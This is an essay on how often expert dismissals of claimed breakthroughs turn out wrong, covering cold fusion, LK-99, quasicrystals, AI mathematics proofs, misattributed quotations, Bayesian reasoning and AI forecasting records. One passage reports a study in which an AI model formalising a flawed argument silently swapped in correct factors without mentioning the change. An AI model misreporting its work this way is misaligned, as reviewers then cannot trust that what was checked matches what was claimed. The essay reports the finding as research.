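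The missing neutrons ruled out ordinary fusion as the source of the extra heat, but they did not rule out the heat itself. Fleischmann and Pons replied that some unknown nuclear process must be producing it. Testing this required careful heat measurements and a comparison with cells of ordinary water, which should have stayed cooler if deuterium was the fuel. When a chemist asked about such a comparison in April, Pons answered that ordinary water was not necessarily a good baseline. Nathan Lewis's group at Caltech found no extra heat in its own cells. Lewis also pointed out that a single thermometer can mislead in unstirred liquid because some parts are warmer than others.

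In November 1989, about eight months after the press conference announcing cold fusion, a US Energy Department panel reported that it had found no convincing evidence of useful heat from fusion. It advised against a special research programme but was open to modest funding for well-designed experiments.

Between 2015 and 2019, Google spent about $10 million on a new search for cold fusion by about 30 researchers. They reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of it. But they had struggled to pack as much hydrogen into the palladium as believers say cold fusion requires, so they did not claim to have tested every version of the idea. Believers can always propose conditions that nobody has yet reached, so no experiment can rule out every version.

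### LK-99

Physicists settled the case of LK-99 in under a month. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but every known one needs extreme cold or enormous pressure. On 22 July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea posted papers claiming that LK-99, a lead compound containing some copper, was a superconductor at normal pressure and at temperatures up to 127 °C. Its resistance dropped sharply at about 104 °C, and a video showed a piece half floating above a magnet.

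Lee and Kim had published their recipe for LK-99, and laboratories around the world tried it within days. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature at which the material's resistance dropped. The recipe also produces copper sulphide, whose resistance falls steeply as it cools past 104 °C. Physicists in Beijing measured copper sulphide and found a similar drop. Ordinary magnetism could explain why the sample partly floated, since one edge always stayed on the magnet. A group at the Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals of LK-99, free of copper sulphide. The crystals were transparent and had a resistance of millions of ohms, so the compound was an insulator. *Nature* reported that the mystery was solved on 16 August, 25 days after the papers appeared.

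### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, said that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and the matter was settled within about a day.

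Bloom was right that GPT-5 had not solved these problems, but he did not claim that AI systems would be unable to solve others. Original solutions soon followed, so anyone who took the episode as a sign that they were far off was wrong. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI systems had solved number 728 on Bloom's list more or less on their own. Later that year an OpenAI model found what Smithsonian Magazine calls a clever solution to an Erdős problem from 1946, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's AI models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

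OpenAI then made much larger claims. On 26 October 2026 it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can run. It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists accepted the Yang–Mills proof on 10 November, though they did not claim to understand it fully. The proof covers only half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

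On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude model had proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later.

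### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's first claim to a Millennium problem is less settled. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize question is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims that a fluid at rest can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find the proof, and a second model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

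The idea of a blow-up had been unpopular. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, recalled in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that "ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes". He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had since produced blow-ups in related equations by stacking infinitely many smooth flows, but the force driving the combined flow was not smooth. OpenAI's agents and a rival pair, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, relied heavily on this work.

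Early doubts were about access to the evidence. On the day of the announcement, Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had held a call with reporters, whereas its rivals had published machine-checkable proofs. OpenAI released a written proof and the Lean code. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said that the problem "may finally have been resolved", and on 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that it had "apparently been settled". Later that month, mathematicians said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the result because the code had passed Lean's check, but that they could learn little from the 166-page paper.

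Lean checks only the proof it receives, which may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a false argument for a true statement and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the proof.

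Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. To bound the size of one function, for example, the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result assumes control of five, so it proves less. A later bound on pressure differs in its formula and its method. They do not say the written proof is wrong, and accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

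Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that people also have to confirm that the statement at the top of the Lean file correctly states the real problem. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, said that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes result as confidently as the Riemann proof. The Clay Institute will not consider any solution until two years after publication, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

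The result is therefore probably correct, but mathematicians have not finished checking it. The version without an outside force is less settled. Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a blow-up of that kind on 20 November, but their paper depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with it.

### Quasicrystals: a real result rejected

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed sharp spots in rings of ten. Sharp spots mean that the atoms are arranged in an orderly way, but according to textbooks no crystal could have tenfold symmetry.

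The textbook rule is a theorem. Suppose a pattern repeats at regular intervals and looks the same after a turn through an angle θ. The turn must carry each point of the repeating grid to another point of the grid, which is possible only if 2cos θ is a whole number. For a quarter turn it is 0, and for a sixth of a turn it is 1. For a tenth of a turn it is

2cos 36° ≈ 1.618

so no repeating pattern can have tenfold symmetry.

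The head of Shechtman's research group gave him a textbook and later asked him to leave the group. A journal rejected his first paper, and he did not publish the result until November 1984. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, argued that Shechtman had been looking at twins, ordinary crystals that had grown together at angles and so imitated the forbidden symmetry. The suspicion was reasonable, but Shechtman had looked for twins on the first day and found none, and other laboratories quickly reproduced his pattern. By 1987 researchers had grown crystals large enough for good X-ray measurements, which convinced most crystallographers. Pauling was never convinced, and kept revising his twin model until shortly before he died in 1994. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

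The theorem is still true, but it covers only patterns that repeat, and the atoms in Shechtman's alloy follow a strict order that never repeats. Much like Newcomb, his critics applied sound mathematics to cases outside its assumptions.

### The marks of a sound dismissal

Good dismissals seem to involve a measurable quantity, a control and a failed replication. A control is a comparison in which the supposed cause is missing, such as a run of Blondlot's apparatus without its prism. The table shows which of these features correct and mistaken dismissals had.

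| Dismissed | Measured quantity | Control or comparison | Attempts to repeat it | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | Positions of the bands | Prism removed | Succeeded in France, failed elsewhere | Right |
| Polywater | Amount of impurities | Human sweat | Succeeded in many laboratories | Right |
| Cold fusion | Neutrons and heat | Ordinary water | Mostly failed | Right |
| LK-99 | Electrical resistance | Pure crystals, copper sulphide | Failed | Right |
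| GPT-5's Erdős solutions | None | Earlier papers | Not needed | Right |
| Quasicrystals | Angles between spots | Search for twins | Succeeded | Wrong |
| Newcomb on flight | Weight per square foot of wing | None | Earlier machines had failed | Wrong |
| Rutherford on atomic energy | One hit per 100 million protons | None | Every laboratory lost energy | Right about protons, wrong about atoms in general |

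False claims fail replication less reliably than people usually assume. Dozens of scientists reported seeing N-rays, and many laboratories reported making polywater, because they repeated the original procedure along with its flaw. Controls exposed both errors. Refuting the Erdős claim required no experiment, only knowledge of what "open" meant on the website.

Among dismissals of claims, a well-chosen control distinguished the correct ones from the mistaken ones. Shechtman's critics had no control result that went against him, and the editors who doubted the Wrights in January 1906 had not yet questioned the witnesses. But this is partly true by definition, since a dismissal is nearly always right if the claim has failed a sound test. The distinction is also little help on the day of an announcement, when nobody has run the test yet.

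Critics of cold fusion and of quasicrystals could both say that accepted theory forbade the result. But Shechtman's critics had to explain away a pattern that was plainly visible in his microscope, while the cold fusion experiments in Utah showed almost none of the overwhelming signal that fusion should have produced.

A correct figure and a record of past failures do not distinguish sound forecasts from unsound ones. Newcomb and Rutherford could each point to both, and their forecasts were wrong. A controlled test can show that an existing machine does not work as its inventor claims, but nobody can run one on a method that does not exist yet.

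A long history of failure does not reliably show that a goal is impossible. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle. It was right about both, decades before physicists established the conservation of energy and more than a century before a mathematician proved that the circle cannot be squared with ruler and compass. Newcomb wrongly drew the same conclusion about flying machines after centuries of failed attempts.

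Readers can still judge a forecast better by checking whether its reason applies to every possible method. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, and the weight of air limits the lift of every balloon. Newcomb's reason for rejecting explosive rainmaking applied to the method that Congress had paid for, and he was right about that method.

Edward Witten, a mathematical physicist who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, guessed in November 2026 that the unsolved half of the problem, known as the mass gap, was "pretty far off". He admitted that he might sound foolish. The AI proof of the first half built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten knows of no comparable work on the mass gap. He based his guess on the lack of a promising method. Someone could find one at any time, but other people at least know what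 to look for.

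## How typical mistaken dismissals are

People who compile lists of experts' famous mistakes leave out nearly all the dismissals that turned out right, so a long list is no evidence that experts are often wrong. For example, Edward Witten's remark that a proof of the mass gap was "pretty far off" will join those lists if someone proves it next year, but hardly anyone will remember the remark if the problem is still open in fifty years.

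Collectors also compile these lists by starting from breakthroughs and looking back for doubters, so they learn how often experts had dismissed technologies that later arrived. Most readers want to know how likely a technology is to arrive soon after an expert dismisses it. That likelihood can be very low even if experts had dismissed most of the breakthroughs.

### What a dismissal does to the odds

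Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(arrives | dismissed) = P(dismissed | arrives) × P(arrives) ÷ P(dismissed)

The upright bar means "given that", and P(dismissed) covers all dismissals, right and wrong. Suppose people have proposed 1,000 technologies, and 5 per cent of them will arrive within five years. Suppose also that experts dismiss 30 per cent of the ones that will arrive and 90 per cent of the others. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. The experts then dismiss 15 of the 50 arrivals and 855 of the 950 others, so the chance that a dismissed technology arrives is

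15 ÷ (15 + 855) ≈ 1.7%

The dismissal lowers the chance from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent. The table shows how that chance changes if experts dismiss a larger share of the arrivals.

| Share of arrivals that experts dismiss | Wrong dismissals | Right dismissals | Chance of arrival after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 855 | 1.7% |
| 70% | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |
| 100% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |

In the 70 per cent row, a collector could truthfully report that experts had dismissed most breakthroughs, even though 96 per cent of the experts' dismissals would be right. In the last row, where experts dismiss every breakthrough, more than 94 per cent of their dismissals would still be right. But a dismissal in that row is no reason to lower one's estimate of a technology's chances, because experts dismiss the technologies that arrive slightly more often than those that fail.

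The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 5 per cent. Someone who knew about the Go networks of December 2014 might have put the chance of a win over the best players within five years at 50 per cent. A dismissal would lower that to 25 per cent if it came from experts who dismiss 30 per cent of breakthroughs that do arrive, but only to 44 per cent if they dismiss 70 per cent of them. A single rate for all dismissals would therefore be misleading in any field where a working method is improving quickly.

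### Experts who always say no

An expert can be right almost every time and still tell us nothing. Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, makes this point about people whose job is to notice rare exceptions. His first example, which thezvi quotes in *Rock is Strong*, is a security guard at a pillow shop. Thieves rob a building like his perhaps once every decade or two, and the noises he hears turn out to be the wind. If he stops checking and assumes every noise is the wind, he will be right nearly every time, but he will be of no use to the shop.

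In the example of 1,000 technologies, an expert who dismisses all of them is right 95 per cent of the time. But because he dismisses every technology, his opinion doesn't change the 5 per cent chance that any one of them will arrive. Experts who dismiss 30 per cent of the technologies that arrive and 90 per cent of those that fail are right less often, 89 per cent of the time, but their opinions are much more useful, because a technology they don't dismiss has a 27 per cent chance of arriving.

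Alexander also warns that several experts who rely on the same rule of thumb can appear to have reached their views independently. If each expert dismisses 30 per cent of technologies that arrive and 90 per cent of those that fail, each independent dismissal divides the odds of arrival by three. Ten would divide the odds by about 59,000, reducing a 5 per cent chance to about one in a million. If nine of the ten experts were repeating the first, the chance would still be 1.7 per cent. The physicists and chemists who agreed with Rutherford in 1933 were probably closer to the second case, because they all knew the same discouraging figures for the same method.

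### Four cases from an unknown total

According to Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Toby Ord, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on the same four cases from flight and atomic energy. Aird guesses that they either went looking for mistakes or remembered the ones that suited their point. If so, he argues, the cases show only that people who wanted examples of mistaken experts could find four. They would be almost as likely to find four if experts were right 99 per cent of the time as if experts were right 1 per cent of the time.

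Suppose there are 10,000 expert dismissals on record. If experts are right 99 per cent of the time, 100 of these are mistaken, and if they are right 1 per cent of the time, 9,900 are. A determined searcher will find four mistaken ones in either case, so finding them is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. Four dismissals picked at random would be much better evidence. The chance that all four were mistaken would be about 96 per cent if experts were nearly always wrong, but only one in 100 million if they were nearly always right.

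However, Aird's argument works only if the total number of dismissals is large. If there were only 100 and experts were right 99 per cent of the time, we would expect one mistake, and the chance of four or more would be about 2 per cent. Finding four would be good evidence that experts are right less than 99 per cent of the time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on technological trends at the research group AI Impacts, made a similar point in reply, writing that even hand-picked anecdotes are useful if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only 100 important technologies, he argued, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, there is at least a 2 per cent chance that the next one will surprise almost the whole world. He admitted that he had no principled way to judge importance, but thought both might belong in the top 20, which would raise the figure to 10 per cent.

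Aird agreed that this was a good point he had not considered. The point matters to a government that wants to know whether the next major technology will catch it unprepared. But Kokotajlo's 2 per cent is a share of arrivals, so it is little help in judging how far to trust a dismissal. If we treat surprise as a rough sign that experts had dismissed the technology, his figure is a minimum for the first column of the table. Most dismissals would still be right even if the figure in that column were 100 per cent.

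Another commenter defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, in which someone who has no idea how much a jelly baby weighs learns a lot from weighing one. This is true if the sweet is picked at random. If a friend picked out the heaviest in the packet, its weight is only an upper limit for the others. Aird replied that he was more concerned about how people had chosen the cases than about how few there were.

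A third commenter objected to Aird's scrutiny of the individual cases because one can nearly always find some reason not to count a failed prediction as serious. The commenter doubted that the four famous predictions were more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. If Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years doesn't count because he gave it privately, and Fermi's "remote possibility" doesn't count because he worded it badly, then private or badly worded dismissals that proved correct shouldn't count either.

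Aird also suspected that clear cases may be hard to find, because three authors used the same murky ones. This is weak evidence that experts are fairly reliable, but he thought it more likely that the authors had influenced each other, and he had not searched for other cases himself.

### Jumps in technological trends

Kokotajlo suggested a less selective sample. He and his colleagues at AI Impacts had collected cases in which some measure of technology suddenly jumped ahead of its trend, and he wondered how many of these jumps had surprised people at the time. They had picked the cases because a trend seemed to break, whether or not anyone had made a memorable remark about it.

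AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group later expanded, measures a jump by how many years it is ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The investigation calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

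AI Impacts (2019) examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them, or 32 per cent. Ten events caused all of these jumps. The researchers started from about ninety suggestions, gathered partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They followed no formal procedure for choosing which to study, and warn that they were deliberately looking for jumps. The 32 per cent is therefore a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are.

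Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses what lay behind each of the ten events. The table gives seven of them.

| Event | Jump in years | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 | One engineer wanted to build a giant ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships for short messages |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | The German army wanted to frighten a distant city |
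| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range to cross |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | New physics and a huge budget |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | Rockets finally had the range to cross |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 140 | A new class of materials |

Many of these jumps had little to do with what experts thought possible. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. Someone could have foreseen those losses without doubting that Isambard Kingdom Brunel could build the ship. Grace suggests that a gun like the Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

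She also argues that people could have predicted the missile's jump in speed. An unpowered projectile has to launch at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane at the time. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have worked out that the speed record would jump as soon as a rocket could make the crossing.

Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors fit the pattern of a mistaken dismissal better. The 1957 theory of superconductivity won a Nobel Prize, and physicists took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later another ceramic did so at over 90 kelvin. As with quasicrystals, physicists had assumed that a limit that held for familiar materials applied to all materials.

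The Wrights' first flight, the best-known case, is not among the ten. Their Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, Grace calculates, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The jump came in 1919, when nobody doubted that aeroplanes could fly. A study of broken trends can therefore miss the most relevant surprises and include events that surprised nobody in the field.

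In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection of cases by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each and judged whether its progress had jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies, and guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8 per cent of the 50. His judgements are subjective, and he suspected that his interest in jumps had led him to see too many.

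Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts' for estimating how common jumps are, because Wikipedia's editors probably weren't thinking about jumps when they made the list. But a history of technology leaves out things people hoped for and never got, such as weather control and passenger wings, so neither sample includes the dismissals that proved correct. Adding expert opinions to either sample would show how often experts dismissed technologies that later arrived, but estimating how often dismissals are mistaken would also require data on the dismissed technologies that never did.

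One commenter on Sempere's work also doubted that a smooth graph means people weren't surprised. A few specialists may have watched a number climb for years while everyone else, including governments, noticed nothing until the technology affected them.

### Lord Kelvin and other misquoted experts

Even the examples of mistaken dismissals need checking. Nearly every collection quotes Lord Kelvin, the physicist and president of the Royal Society, as saying in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists this as a misquotation with no known authentic source. A University of St Andrews page of his sayings includes it without naming an occasion, directly above words that he did write.

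On 8 December 1896, Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He was replying to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who flew in large kites and was trying to rebuild the Aeronautical Society, which had shrunk to three members. Kelvin expected no good results from any of the trials he had heard of, and he did not care to join the society. An essay from the University of Houston shortens the quotation to "not a molecule of faith" in flight, which omits his exception for balloons.

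Kelvin dropped his exception for balloons in a newspaper interview in April 1902. Asked whether an airship could cross the Atlantic, he said it was impossible because no motive power could drive a balloon through the air. He added that neither balloons nor aeroplanes would ever be practically successful. Alberto Santos-Dumont had steered a petrol-driven airship round the Eiffel Tower six months earlier. The invented quotation can therefore be removed from lists of mistaken dismissals, but Kelvin still belongs on them for a real statement that was at least as mistaken.

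Kelvin was right about radio the same week. The Spectator (1902) reported that on 22 April he told scientists in New York that wireless telegraphy across the oceans would shortly succeed. New Zealand Herald's *Wireless Telegraphy* (1902) describes a telegram to the New Zealand government reporting that Kelvin thought a wireless link of about 1,000 miles between Honolulu and Fanning Island was practicable. The minister, Joseph Ward, decided to wait and see, since an undersea cable would cost £200,000 and Marconi's instruments only a few hundred. Kelvin was not being especially bold, because Guglielmo Marconi had already received a signal across the Atlantic in December 1901. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) lists him as declaring in 1897 that "radio has no future", but if he ever said so, he had changed his mind by 1902.

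Futility Closet also claims that Kelvin called X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them. According to the same list, he announced in 1900 that physics had nothing new left to discover. He actually gave a lecture that April about two serious problems, which he called clouds, with the existing theory of heat and light.

Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, supposedly said in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented", but the quotation is poorly supported. His report for that year describes the growing number of patents and the country's need for more inventions. The sentence appears in a joke in the comic magazine *Punch*'s almanac for 1899. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, may also have contributed to the story. He told Congress in 1843 that progress seemed to promise a time "when human improvement must end", but he meant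 this as a rhetorical flourish about how fast invention was moving.

Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers", but nobody has found this in his speeches or papers. The quote most likely comes from a shareholders' meeting in 1953, where his son said that IBM had gone on a sales tour for a new machine expecting five orders and had come home with eighteen.

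*The Experts Speak* (1984), by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, is the best-known collection of this kind and includes both lines. Unlike most such collections, it gives sources for its quotations, but its source for both of these is another collection, *Facts and Fallacies* (1981). Later compilers could then cite Cerf and Navasky, so two or three books with the same quotation are not independent sources for it.

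Real quotations can also be given the wrong date. A list on a Bilkent University website dates a dismissal of moon travel by the radio pioneer Lee de Forest to 1926, but he said it in 1957. The wrong date makes him look better, because it puts his dismissal 43 years before the 1969 landing instead of 12. AeroSavvy's *Aviation Quotes* includes a 1905 description of flying machines as "complete nonsense", attributed to a Sir Stanley Mosley, but found no reliable source for the words and no sign of who Mosley was. Aird looked up the first and last quotations in a list of flight sceptics that Yudkowsky had cited. He verified the first but found the last only on pages that gave no source.

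A book like *The Experts Speak* cannot show how often expert dismissals are mistaken, even with its false quotations removed, because Cerf and Navasky set out to collect only mistakes.

### Clarke's first law

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned such stories into a rule in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, but "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible. Clarke used Newcomb and Rutherford, among others, as examples in the surrounding chapters, so their mistakes can't also be used to test the rule.

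Clarke's first law is hard to test because waiting can settle a claim about what is possible in only one direction. A working machine proves that the machine was possible, but failed attempts don't prove that it is impossible, since someone may still build it. Anyone who counts only the settled cases will therefore find that scientists who said "possible" were right and those who said "impossible" were wrong, even if most of those who said "impossible" were correct. Mathematics and some physical laws are exceptions, because a proof can show that something is impossible.

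Age does not explain much either. Newcomb was 68 when he wrote against flying machines in October 1903, but Octave Chanute was about the same age when he predicted powered flight within a year or so. Kelvin was 77 when he was wrong about aeroplanes and right about radio in the same week. Among the inventors who doubted their own success, Wilbur Wright was 34, Fermi 37 and Szilard 40. Clarke half-jokingly counted physicists as elderly from the age of thirty, which would include Fermi and Szilard, but by that definition his law covers almost every distinguished physicist.

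In 1977 Isaac Asimov, another science fiction writer, added that if the public enthusiastically supports an idea that elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right after all. He had no count of cases to support this, but his addition does allow for the many popular ideas, such as perpetual motion, that scientists correctly reject.

### "We have seen many wonders"

At the end of his *McClure's* article, Newcomb warned against arguing from past surprises, of which he later became an example. He thought the common reply "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was a bad inference about "a wonder long sought and never found".

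Newcomb supported the warning by arguing that the wisest person of 1801, if asked to imagine the next hundred years' inventions, would probably have named a flying machine but not the steamship, railway, telegraph or telephone. He concluded that people rarely get the inventions they have long wanted, and that the twentieth century would bring other surprises.

Newcomb argues here from a base rate, but he chose his examples as selectively as any collector of expert mistakes. John Fitch ran a steamboat service on the Delaware River in 1790. A year later Erasmus Darwin, a physician and grandfather of the naturalist, published a poem predicting that steam would soon drive barges, fast carriages and flying chariots. Steam-powered boats and carriages both existed by 1901, so imagined inventions do sometimes get built. Newcomb was right that past wonders do not make every wonder possible, but he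 needed to count carefully how many long-sought goals had been reached and how many had not before he could say much about flight.

People still use Newcomb's mistake to make the inference he warned against. *Historical Perspective* tells how he "conclusively" ruled out human flight shortly before the Wrights achieved it. The page is on a website named after a wheel that Johann Bessler exhibited in Germany from 1712 as a perpetual motion machine. It never mentions perpetual motion, but the site's readers can easily compare the dismissal of flight with the dismissal of perpetual motion.

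The Wrights used an established equation for lift, and no flying machine has ever broken the conservation of energy, as Bessler's wheel would have had to do. *Historical Perspective* wrongly states that the Wrights succeeded by using principles completely unknown to physics at the time. The comparison with Bessler depends on this error, which makes flight look like a case in which inventors overcame the known laws of nature and so suggests that Bessler might have done the same.

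The comparison is also weak under Bayes' rule. Physicists dismiss every perpetual motion machine, so their dismissal of a new one barely changes the odds that it works, but those odds were already close to zero.

### A study that could measure the rate

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher whom Aird quotes, complained that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few successes and people who doubt it list a few failures. To avoid choosing examples this way, researchers would have to collect dismissals without knowing whether they turned out to be right.

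Researchers could begin by choosing the sources in advance, for instance every tenth issue of *Nature*, *Scientific American* and a few engineering journals from 1900 to 2000. They would read each issue in full and copy out every statement by a recognized expert about whether people would achieve some capability, including hopeful statements to compare with the dismissals. Experts seldom deny absurd ideas in print, so the journals would underrepresent the dismissals most likely to be correct, and the researchers would have to acknowledge this.

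A different person should do each part of the work. One would decide whether a statement counts as a dismissal, using only the speaker's words and position. Another would write down what would prove it wrong, and a third would look up whether that happened within five, ten or twenty years. They would all know that aeroplanes succeeded, and such knowledge could bias their judgements, but most of the statements would concern obscure pumps, dyes and engines whose fate they would not know.

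To estimate the remaining terms in Bayes' rule, the researchers would also need a list of goals that people were pursuing at the time, including those that failed. Prize announcements and research proposals would be good sources because they were written before anyone knew the outcome. The researchers could then compare how often experts had dismissed the goals that people reached and the ones they didn't.

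The study would have to be large. Among 100 dismissals, a rate of 1.7 per cent would give about two mistakes and a rate of 3.9 per cent about four, and chance could easily produce either number whichever rate was true. With 1,000 independent dismissals, the margin of error would run from roughly 0.9 to 2.5 per cent for the lower rate and from 2.7 to 5.1 per cent for the higher, so the two ranges would no longer overlap. But dismissals of the same technology are not independent, since fifty dismissals of the aeroplane all became wrong on the same day. The researchers would therefore have to count technologies as well as statements, and might need several thousand statements.

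Studies of expert dismissals should record the reason for each one. If Rutherford's and Coulom's mistakes are typical, experts who rule out one method should be wrong more often than experts who rule out every method. About 300 independent dismissals of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

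## How recent forecasts about AI have fared

Nobody has run such a study on old journals, but AI researchers have done something similar for their own field. Since 2021 they have asked people to forecast what AI systems will achieve by a given date, usually as a number, and have scored the forecasts once the date came. The researchers collected these forecasts before knowing how they would turn out, which avoids most of the selection bias in lists of famous mistakes.

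One remaining bias is that many of the questions are about the best score any program will have reached on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that researchers usually build from problems current programs fail. The best score can rise but never fall, so a forecast of no change can only be wrong by being too low.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI.

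| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Better language models helped with all four tests, so the results in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'.

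The same superforecasters and experts expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

The experts therefore forecast more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Their better results on AI may be due as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of the subject. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link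 between accuracy on these questions and how likely participants thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

### A contest on school mathematics

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group built the MATH benchmark, began a similar contest in August 2021, when the best program solved 6.9 per cent of the benchmark's problems. Paid forecasters on a platform called Hypermind predicted that the best score would be 12.7 per cent on 30 June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3 per cent (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

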